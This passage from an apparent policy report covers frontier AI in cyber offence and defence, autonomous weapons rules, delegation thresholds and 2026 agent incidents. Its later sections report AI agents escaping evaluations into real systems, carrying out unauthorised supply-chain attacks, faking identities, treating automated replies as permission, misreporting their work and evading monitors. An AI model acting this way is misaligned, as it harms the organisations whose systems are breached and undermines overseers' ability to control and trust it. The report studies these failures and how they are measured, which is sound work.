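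Moussouris argues on the Luta Security website that "Bug identification was never the bottleneck. Process is." If she is right, the number of flaws the Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects will be a poor measure of whether it works. The Treasury would do better to measure the time from a flaw's first report to a patch on most affected machines. Moussouris urged the department to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

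### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders have to protect every machine, because an attacker needs only one way in. Their code also has to be more reliable than the attacker's. An exploit that fails nine times out of ten may still be worth using, but a patch that crashes computers at one hospital in ten would be a disaster. Some systems can't be patched at all. CISA advised organisations that still relied on old, unsupported versions of PHP to take those systems offline, which is hard to do if the systems run something essential.

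Attackers also don't have to wait long for capable models that nobody can monitor or withdraw. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A full attempt at the 32-step network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model did not get as far.

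If that gap held, an open-weight model as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was such a large advance that others might take longer to match it. In July, AISI and the American testing centre jointly found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, also trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability.

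Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can examine source code that an attacker may never see, and they can do so before releasing a program. Once users install a fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw against them. Developers may also give defenders early access to the best models. Even a few months' head start could be enough to fix the worst flaws in widely used software, provided that maintainers can keep up with the reports. A skilled intruder must also avoid detection, an area where Irregular found almost no improvement.

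In the long run, this could favour defenders, because a thoroughly searched program should contain fewer serious flaws. But new code brings new mistakes, and programmers are now producing more of it with AI. Much depends on whether they use the same models to check code before releasing it.

In the next few years the gains will probably be uneven. The maker of a major browser can find a flaw, fix it and update most users automatically within days. A rural water utility may depend on equipment that nobody has updated for a decade. If the utility can't afford to replace that equipment, it gains little from a model that lists the flaws, while the same list would be very useful to an attacker.

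## Can frontier models be relied on in autonomous weapons and drones?

Weapons that choose their own targets are much older than frontier models. Since about 1980, American warships have carried guns that use much simpler software to detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a further human command. A frontier model adds the ability to take an order in ordinary language and work out what a group of machines should do. How far a commander can rely on the model depends largely on which part of the system it controls.

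### The layers of an autonomous system

The lowest layer keeps the drone flying and on course. An autopilot reads motion sensors and adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. Navigation software finds the drone's position from satellite signals or, if an enemy jams those, by comparing camera images with a stored map.

Target recognition usually runs on a small neural network trained on labelled pictures of tanks, launchers and other objects. Like the original Maven software, it performs only one task. It fits on a computer board that draws a few watts to a few tens of watts.

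Drones that work as a group also need a way to divide tasks, often by a method that resembles an auction. Software on each drone estimates the time and fuel needed to reach each target, and the drone with the lowest estimate for a target is assigned it. The calculation takes little computing power, but the drones have to exchange messages by radio, so engineers keep the messages short and design the group to keep working when some messages are lost.

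Large language models are a poor fit for small drones. The biggest open-weight models have around a trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, these fill about 500 gigabytes, many times the memory of a small drone's computer, and the servers that run them draw kilowatts of power. Running the model in a distant data centre would avoid carrying this hardware, but the drone would then depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam or trace. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would also travel more than 80 metres during a two-second wait for an answer. An uncrewed ship has room and power for a server, and a large drone could carry a small language model, though small models lack much of the ability that makes frontier models attractive.

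The top layer, which turns a commander's words into orders for the machines, suits a language model much better. Suppose an officer wants a group of drones to search the valley north of a bridge for air-defence vehicles and stay away from a nearby village. A model at the command post converts this into instructions for the drones' software: the corners of the search area, a no-fly zone, the type of vehicle, and an order to report without attacking. A conventional program checks that the drones have enough battery and that the area lies within the unit's boundaries. The officer looks at the result on a map and approves it.

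A mistake here can be as serious as an aiming error. If the model picks the wrong bridge, the recognition software may work correctly but search the wrong valley. If the model omits the village, nothing directs the drones to avoid it. The officer has a fair chance of noticing such mistakes on the map if there is time to look.

The Pentagon tested this idea in a $100 million prize contest, opened in January 2026, for software to command drone swarms by voice. Bloomberg reported in February that one entry used OpenAI's technology, only to convert spoken orders into digital instructions, and that SpaceX and xAI were also competing. It later reported that Anthropic had submitted a proposal, which the Pentagon did not select. The contest's later stages were to cover sharing information about targets and running whole missions from launch to finish. Even if a developer supplies only the translation,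 as OpenAI's stated limits on directing autonomous weapons would suggest, its technology can therefore become part of a system that attacks.

### What Ukraine shows about the last stage of flight

Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The figure is poor evidence for autonomy, because people fly most of these drones by video link. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres of the flight, when jamming gets stronger or the drone drops behind trees.

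Some drones carry a small module that can steer them into a target after the link to the pilot is lost. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that automatic guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit that used to need five to ten drones for each hit would need one or two.

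Her estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and a hit rate doesn't show how often the software drifted from the marked vehicle to something else. Both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which resist jamming and keep the pilot in control to the end, so autonomy is not the only way to deal with a broken link. Still, the gain is large enough to explain why armies want the technology. It comes from small vision software completing an attack on a target a person has chosen, so it is little evidence of whether a frontier model could choose the target.

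### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The directive, as recorded by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has marked is only semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person selected the target.

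The current public version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic tests against an adaptive enemy. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, break off or ask for further instructions. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, that phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

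Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden attack by shooting at objects such as missiles. The old naval guns fall under the second exemption. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

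The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it need not mean manual control. A commander might therefore exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then launch a weapon that picks the individual vehicles. That may be reasonable for a minefield at sea but reckless in a town. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, had described the directive's basic approach as sound.

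Frontier models expose other gaps in the directive. It does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, such as an agent that attacks a network. It is also unclear whether a language model at a command post counts as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links sensors, decisions and strikes as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring that software under review, but it would also create a lot of work, because a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require new approvals, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release.

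All of this is Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Laws passed in 2023 and 2024 require the secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about changes and report on approvals, but not to get their consent. On 19 May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* records his examples, which included machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile after launch. Both uses put few civilians at risk, and a person may have no time to decide in the missile case.

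In NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, the White House ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. No revised text seems to have been public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't easily tell how it applies that version.

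In April, officials approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. The revision envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be consistent with the doctrine, since its new chapter is about the future.

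### Money and a new command

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and fields uncrewed systems in large numbers, had $225 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the administration wants about $54 billion, roughly 240 times as much. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a total of $53.6 billion, though it attaches the figure to Drone Dominance, a programme for buying one-way attack drones, rather than to DAWG:

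| Purpose | Request, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Countering enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

Only about 8% of the total is for collaborative autonomy, the category closest to swarm software. The public breakdown doesn't show how much, if any, would go to frontier developers.

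Congress has not provided the money. The administration put nearly all of it in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, but the Democrats won both houses in November. Banner and Backbone, a newsletter, reports that analysts expect reconciliation to be no longer viable once the new Congress sits in January, and that one thought the programme might get a "fraction" of its request. Hegseth has described the request as a one-time investment. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee supports more spending on drones but argues that progress needs steady annual increases, not one-time infusions of cash. Michael has said that if Congress refuses, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones.

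Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. An internal memo dated 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for choosing a commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. She writes that the command needs authorisation in law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress. The special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, it adds. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence policy bill would authorise a similar command but had not reached a floor vote. The House passed a different version by 216 votes to 212. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets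 Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for including the command in the final bill as weak.

In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote of the drones that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale." The command's mission statement also includes the aim of "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy targets that cost more than the drones. These are sensible tests of whether a weapon is useful, but a dangerous system could pass them unless testers also record strikes on the wrong targets and occasions when a drone should have held back.

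### Why reliability is hard to prove

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI deciding what to hit, but says people would first need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). There are several obstacles to that confidence.

Even a very low error rate can be too high when real targets are scarce. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system, which can run largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles in that war and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A system that mistook only one in 10,000 of those flights for an enemy would make about four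 such mistakes. Hegseth wants to field hundreds of thousands of autonomous systems and eventually millions, so even a rare fault could occur often.

Testers would struggle to find an error that rare. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that it errs less than once in 10,000 attempts, they need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. They may have to repeat the trials after a major software update. Simulations make that many trials practical, but they include only the situations that somebody thought to put in them.

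The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. In NSPM-11, the White House distinguishes reliability (performance under given conditions) from robustness (performance under varied conditions, including some outside the intended use). A network trained to recognise tanks from summer photographs may do badly in snow, or when crews have welded metal cages over the turrets. A person would probably still recognise the tank, but the network may identify it as a different object with high confidence.

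An enemy will create such conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes a test of an American detection system in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent days training the system to spot Marines walking around, and then eight Marines tried to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. In a war, the more worrying deception may be to make a civilian vehicle look like a military one to provoke an attack.

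Officers can phrase the same order in many ways, and a small change of wording can change a language model's response. A model that reads signs, captured documents or intercepted messages may also follow instructions that an enemy has planted in them. If every drone in a swarm depends on the same model, one misunderstanding can send them all to the wrong place, whereas a dozen human pilots would be unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

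Engineers can reduce these risks by not letting the language model control when a weapon fires. Ordinary software can enforce a geographic boundary, a time limit and a list of permitted targets that no output from the model can override. Testing is then much easier because testers can examine those limits directly, but they still can't show that every target inside the boundary will be lawful.

### Compared with what?

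Defenders of autonomy reply that no weapon is free of error, and that autonomous weapons should be compared with what soldiers do now. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under stress reported it descending towards them. At Minab, people failed for years to correct the record of a school. Software doesn't panic or tire, and a drone with nobody aboard can wait for a better look when a frightened pilot might fire. Many weapons already in use involve no judgment once launched or laid. An artillery shell cannot turn away from a bus, and a landmine, which the directive expressly excludes, can kill a farmer years after the war.

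This is a good argument against demanding perfection. If an autonomous weapon hit fewer civilians than artillery on the same missions, there would be a strong case for replacing artillery with it. But nobody has published such a comparison for a weapon that relies on a frontier model, and in most of the examples from Ukraine, people selected the targets. A lower error rate per strike could also still mean more deaths in total if cheap drones led commanders to order many more strikes.

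The Pentagon could collect much of the missing evidence in the exercises it already plans. It could give the same missions, with decoys and civilian vehicles present, to human crews, crews with an AI aid and autonomous systems, and count wrong attacks as carefully as hits. For now, the evidence supports using a frontier model to draft instructions that an officer checks, but not letting it choose whom to attack.

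## How does crossing a threshold change what counts as success?

An officer can use a model to draft orders long before it is fit to choose targets, because a bad strike kills people, while a bad draft only wastes a few minutes. A model can also become able to do a job suddenly, even when its underlying skills improve slowly. Simple arithmetic explains both points, and why an organisation that counts only users and hours saved could miss an important change.

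### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has *n* steps and a model completes each one with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and any failure ends the attempt, the model completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ.

A complete attack on AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps. A model that completes each step 96.3% of the time would finish about 30% of its attempts. Improving by about two percentage points per step, to 98.4%, would double that to about 60%. A larger improvement from a lower starting point, from 80% to 90% per step, would add far fewer finished attempts, raising the share from less than one in 1,000 to about one in 30.

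The record roughly fits this pattern. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported in December 2025 that frontier models still struggled with realistic cyber tasks that require success at several stages. Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and a newer version soon did so in six of ten.

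Real steps are not independent, though. A model that cannot get past one particular defence will fail there every time, however good it is at everything else. A password found early on may make several later steps easy. Agents can also retry after a mistake. Suppose a model with an 80% chance at each step always noticed its failures and got one more try. Its chance per step would rise to 96%, and its chance of finishing all 32 steps would rise from almost nothing to 27%. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter as much as making fewer of them. Irregular's separate benchmark, CyScenarioBench, covers planning, adaptation and recovery over a whole attack.

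Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. The 30% and 60% figures therefore illustrate the formula, but they are weak evidence of a real doubling.

A more recent jump is too large to be luck. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, in which the designers planted no attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra reached its goal in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released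 in 2026 would solve it.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that the network had automated protection but no security staff. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Even so, Sol's score of zero did not indicate how soon a later model would succeed.

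Testers can get more warning by recording how far a model gets before it fails, and how much time and money it needs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same pass rate, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### When is it worth delegating a task?

Let *B* be the benefit when the model succeeds, *L* the loss when it fails, and *C* the cost of checking its work, which the user pays every time. On average, delegating the task gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C*. This is greater than zero when

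*p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a model that drafts reports saves four hours of staff time when it succeeds, wastes one hour when it fails, and needs six minutes of checking either way. With *B* = 4, *L* = 1 and *C* = 0.1, delegation saves time on average if the model succeeds more than 22% of the time. Now suppose the benefit and the checking time are the same, but a failure damages a network that takes staff 1,000 hours to rebuild. The model then has to succeed more than 99.6% of the time.

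A model that succeeds 90% of the time easily passes the first test, gaining an average of 3.4 hours per report, but fails the second, losing an average of more than 96 hours per network task.

Delegating to a model can stop being worthwhile as the model becomes more capable. A weak model with network access can do little damage because it can't break into anything. As the model improves, *p* rises, but so does *L*, since an agent that goes wrong can now reach systems that used to be safe from it. If *p* rose from 90% to 99% while *L* rose from 1 to 1,000, the user would have a better model and a good reason to stop delegating to it. Average performance matters most while failures do little damage, but once they can do serious damage, the user mainly needs to know how rare the worst failures are and how far the damage can spread.

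As with weapons, it is hard to prove that a model meets the higher standard because doing so takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds more than 99.6% of the time, testers would need about 770 trials without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its trials, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

Better checking can lower the success rate a model needs. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on each network task and catches 99% of failures before they do any harm, and each caught failure leaves an hour of work to redo. The average loss from a failure falls from 1,000 hours to about 11, and the required success rate falls to 80%. If the reviewer catches only 90% of failures, the required rate is still 97%. Monitoring is therefore much more valuable when it catches nearly every failure. If checking takes as many hours as a success is worth, no success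 rate is high enough.

The required success rate also depends on who bears the loss. A company that bears only a tenth of the 1,000-hour loss would accept a success rate of just over 96%, while everyone affected would want 99.6%. This gives a government a reason to set rules even if the company is competent and honest about its own interests.

Attackers can accept a much lower success rate, because they often lose little when an attempt fails. If *L* is close to zero, the required success rate is roughly *C*/*B*, where *C* is now the cost of an attempt. At $168 per attempt, an attack that would bring in $100,000 breaks even if it works about once in 600 tries. This understates what real attackers need, since they would also have to get around a model's safeguards and avoid being caught. Even so, a model can be useful to criminals well before it is reliable enough for a careful government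 department. Protection against theft and misuse should therefore start before the model is trusted with important work.

The formula is crude because nobody knows *L* in advance, and an average treats one disaster as equal to many small annoyances. A model can also do harm while completing its task, for example by finding the right answer on a computer it had no permission to enter. To use the formula sensibly, an organisation has to count that as a failure.

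### What each party needs to measure

Once a model can do serious harm, the developer, the government customer and the state all need measures that they could do without when the model mainly wrote memos:

| Who judges | While failures are cheap | Once failures can be very costly | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Users, revenue, speed of release | Secure weights; agents that stay within their authorised scope | Results of attempted thefts by hired testers; rate of out-of-scope actions; time from alert to shutdown |
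| Government customer | Hours saved, share of staff using the model, few refusals | Work that people can audit; continuity of supply | Complete logs; errors found in review; days needed to switch to a tested second model |
| State | Speed of adoption, lead over rivals | Time for defenders to prepare; claims that outsiders can check | Months between defenders' access and attackers' access; share of affected machines patched in that time |

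The older measures still matter, because even a perfectly secure model is worth nothing if nobody uses it, but they now conflict with the newer ones. An army that wants every new model within 30 days has less time to test it, and the developer sells less during each week that defenders spend preparing. A developer that can quickly shut down a misbehaving agent may also be able to cut off a customer in the middle of an operation.

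The Pentagon asked for as few refusals as possible, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats a higher refusal rate as an improvement. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Pentagon and OpenAI have different users in mind, so a single refusal rate for all users is not much use to either.

Audits matter because a model's account of its work may be wrong. AISI found that models did not reliably disclose cheating on its tests when asked, and that their written reasoning often showed no sign of it. A customer therefore needs logs of what an agent did as well as the agent's summary.

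The government's own judgments also need checking. Because the NSA both sets and applies the threshold for covered models, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already hold defence contracts and don't depend on AI developers for money, though they do depend on the government.

Some of the new measures now appear in developers' public reports. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the model's tests and safeguards, has sections on obeying restrictions, unintended communication between agents, and outside testing by AISI. The incidents of 2026 are a better test of how much these criteria count, because publishing a measure is easier than giving something up for it.

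### The agent incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations, because a setup mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet. In late September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises all three cases.

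In an incident of its own, AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". Its instructions named several systems as out of scope but did not specify how the agents could use their open internet connection. OpenAI reports that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

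A count of users or completed tasks would not have recorded any of this as failure, and an agent that broke into a real system might have scored higher for it. The incidents also show that someone has to write down an agent's limits before anyone can measure whether it keeps to them. The AISI case is encouraging because fuller instructions take little effort to write, but worrying because AISI specialises in testing these models and still left a gap in its instructions.

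People made many of the mistakes here, and badly configured test systems are not new. The setup errors became serious because the models were capable enough to exploit them. A less capable model that found the same gap would probably have done nothing with it.

### What OpenAI gave up

In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

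Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new controls also brought significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. It then expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

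On 20 September, a research model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the August rule applied to this run, OpenAI's staff missed their target by a wide margin even though the monitoring system met its own. Few customers would have asked a year earlier how long a developer takes to shut down a run after an alert.

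OpenAI then paused training and most other work with its most capable models. During the pause, it cut off internet access and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let agents escape their restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed them. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

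Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

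On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the clearest case of a developer putting a model's ability to stay within scope ahead of a quick release. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without permission and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

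OpenAI had also been trying to stop its models from giving up on difficult tasks, a habit its staff call laziness. Persistence is valuable in an agent that works alone for hours, but it makes the agent more likely to look for a way around a restriction. A developer that rewards only finished tasks can expect its agents to do this more often.

The decision is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone. Ordinary businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work either.

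### Opposite results on staying within scope

After the July incidents, AISI tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would behave the same way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what Astra would attempt on its own.

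In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack (tampering with software that victims will later use). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although Eastern Eye notes that GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI then specified in the instructions that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is a safeguard only if a person with authority reads the request and can refuse it.

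*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

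Both sets of results could be accurate. AISI's percentages are for completed attacks, which take skill as well as a willingness to ignore limits, so Sol may have made failed attempts that its 6.3% doesn't include. The tests also put the models in different situations, and OpenAI designed its evaluation around a failure it already knew about. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. One plausible reading is that Astra stays within its limits more often in everyday work but can do more damage when it leaves them.

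Neither result shows how often Astra would exceed its authority on a government department's own network with the usual safeguards switched on. The department would have to test that itself, with its own tools and instructions, and repeat the test when the model changes.

### Does competition bring the old measures back?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by describing better documents and lower costs. On a test of professional work, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points for a twentieth of the price.

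The new model had improved much less on safety. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting had been one of GPT-6.1 Astra's shortcomings. GPT-6.2 may still be better than the version OpenAI shelved, but this is a modest result for a release that followed a safety delay.

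Developers face strong pressure to return to the old measures. A developer that waits bears all the disadvantages of waiting, while everyone benefits from the added safety. For much the same reason, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Government customers add to the pressure when they reward the fastest supplier, as the Pentagon does with its 30-day target.

Despite competition, OpenAI kept paying for monitoring, resumed training without internet access, and published the unflattering result on reporting. Buyers could encourage such choices by testing for them. If the Pentagon scored suppliers on out-of-scope actions as well as on speed, being careful could help a developer win contracts. So far, developers have shown that they will accept delays of weeks after an embarrassing incident. Holding back a profitable model for months while a rival sold a similar one would be much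 stronger evidence that their criteria for success had changed.

### Are thresholds arbitrary points on a smooth curve?

Critics can fairly object that no point on the curve of *p*ⁿ is special. A model that completes 29% of attacks is about as dangerous as one that completes 31%. The ranking of models can also depend on the test, as the two results on scope show. A model just below a threshold may cross it the following week without any change to its weights if somebody gives it better tools, a larger budget or a skilled human partner. AISI acknowledged that any of these could have improved the scores on Zero Energy.

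Some decisions have to be yes or no, such as whether a developer releases a model this week or a commander gives an agent access to a network. Somebody has to set a threshold for these decisions, just as a 30 mph speed limit is useful even though driving at 31 doesn't make an accident certain.

The delegation formula also gives a reason to put the threshold near the point where the likely losses begin to exceed the benefits. That point depends on conditions outside the model as well as on the model itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take offline any systems they can't patch or monitor. It also reports his warning that the test does not prove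 AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. If enough organisations followed his advice, a stolen or misused model would do less damage, and the same model could be safe to release more widely.

This suggests that a threshold should move as defences improve, and that safeguards should tighten gradually below it instead of all at once. A sliding scale would follow the risk more closely than a fixed threshold. But it would also leave more to judgment, and a developer in a hurry would find it easier to argue about a point on a scale than to explain why it had crossed a fixed threshold.

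## Who decides what the military may do with a model, the developer or the state?

A capability threshold can determine when a developer must tighten its safeguards, but not what a customer may do with the model afterwards. For most products, the contract sets the permitted uses and few outsiders care. The Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on a contract in early 2026, and their dispute went to two federal courts, which reached opposite results.

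### The limits Anthropic would not drop

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August, made public much of the private history between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's usage policy for its Pentagon partners was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied entirely on the contract to enforce this policy, because it had no technical means of doing so and could not see the military's prompts.

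The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. While the limits were in force, its counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work.

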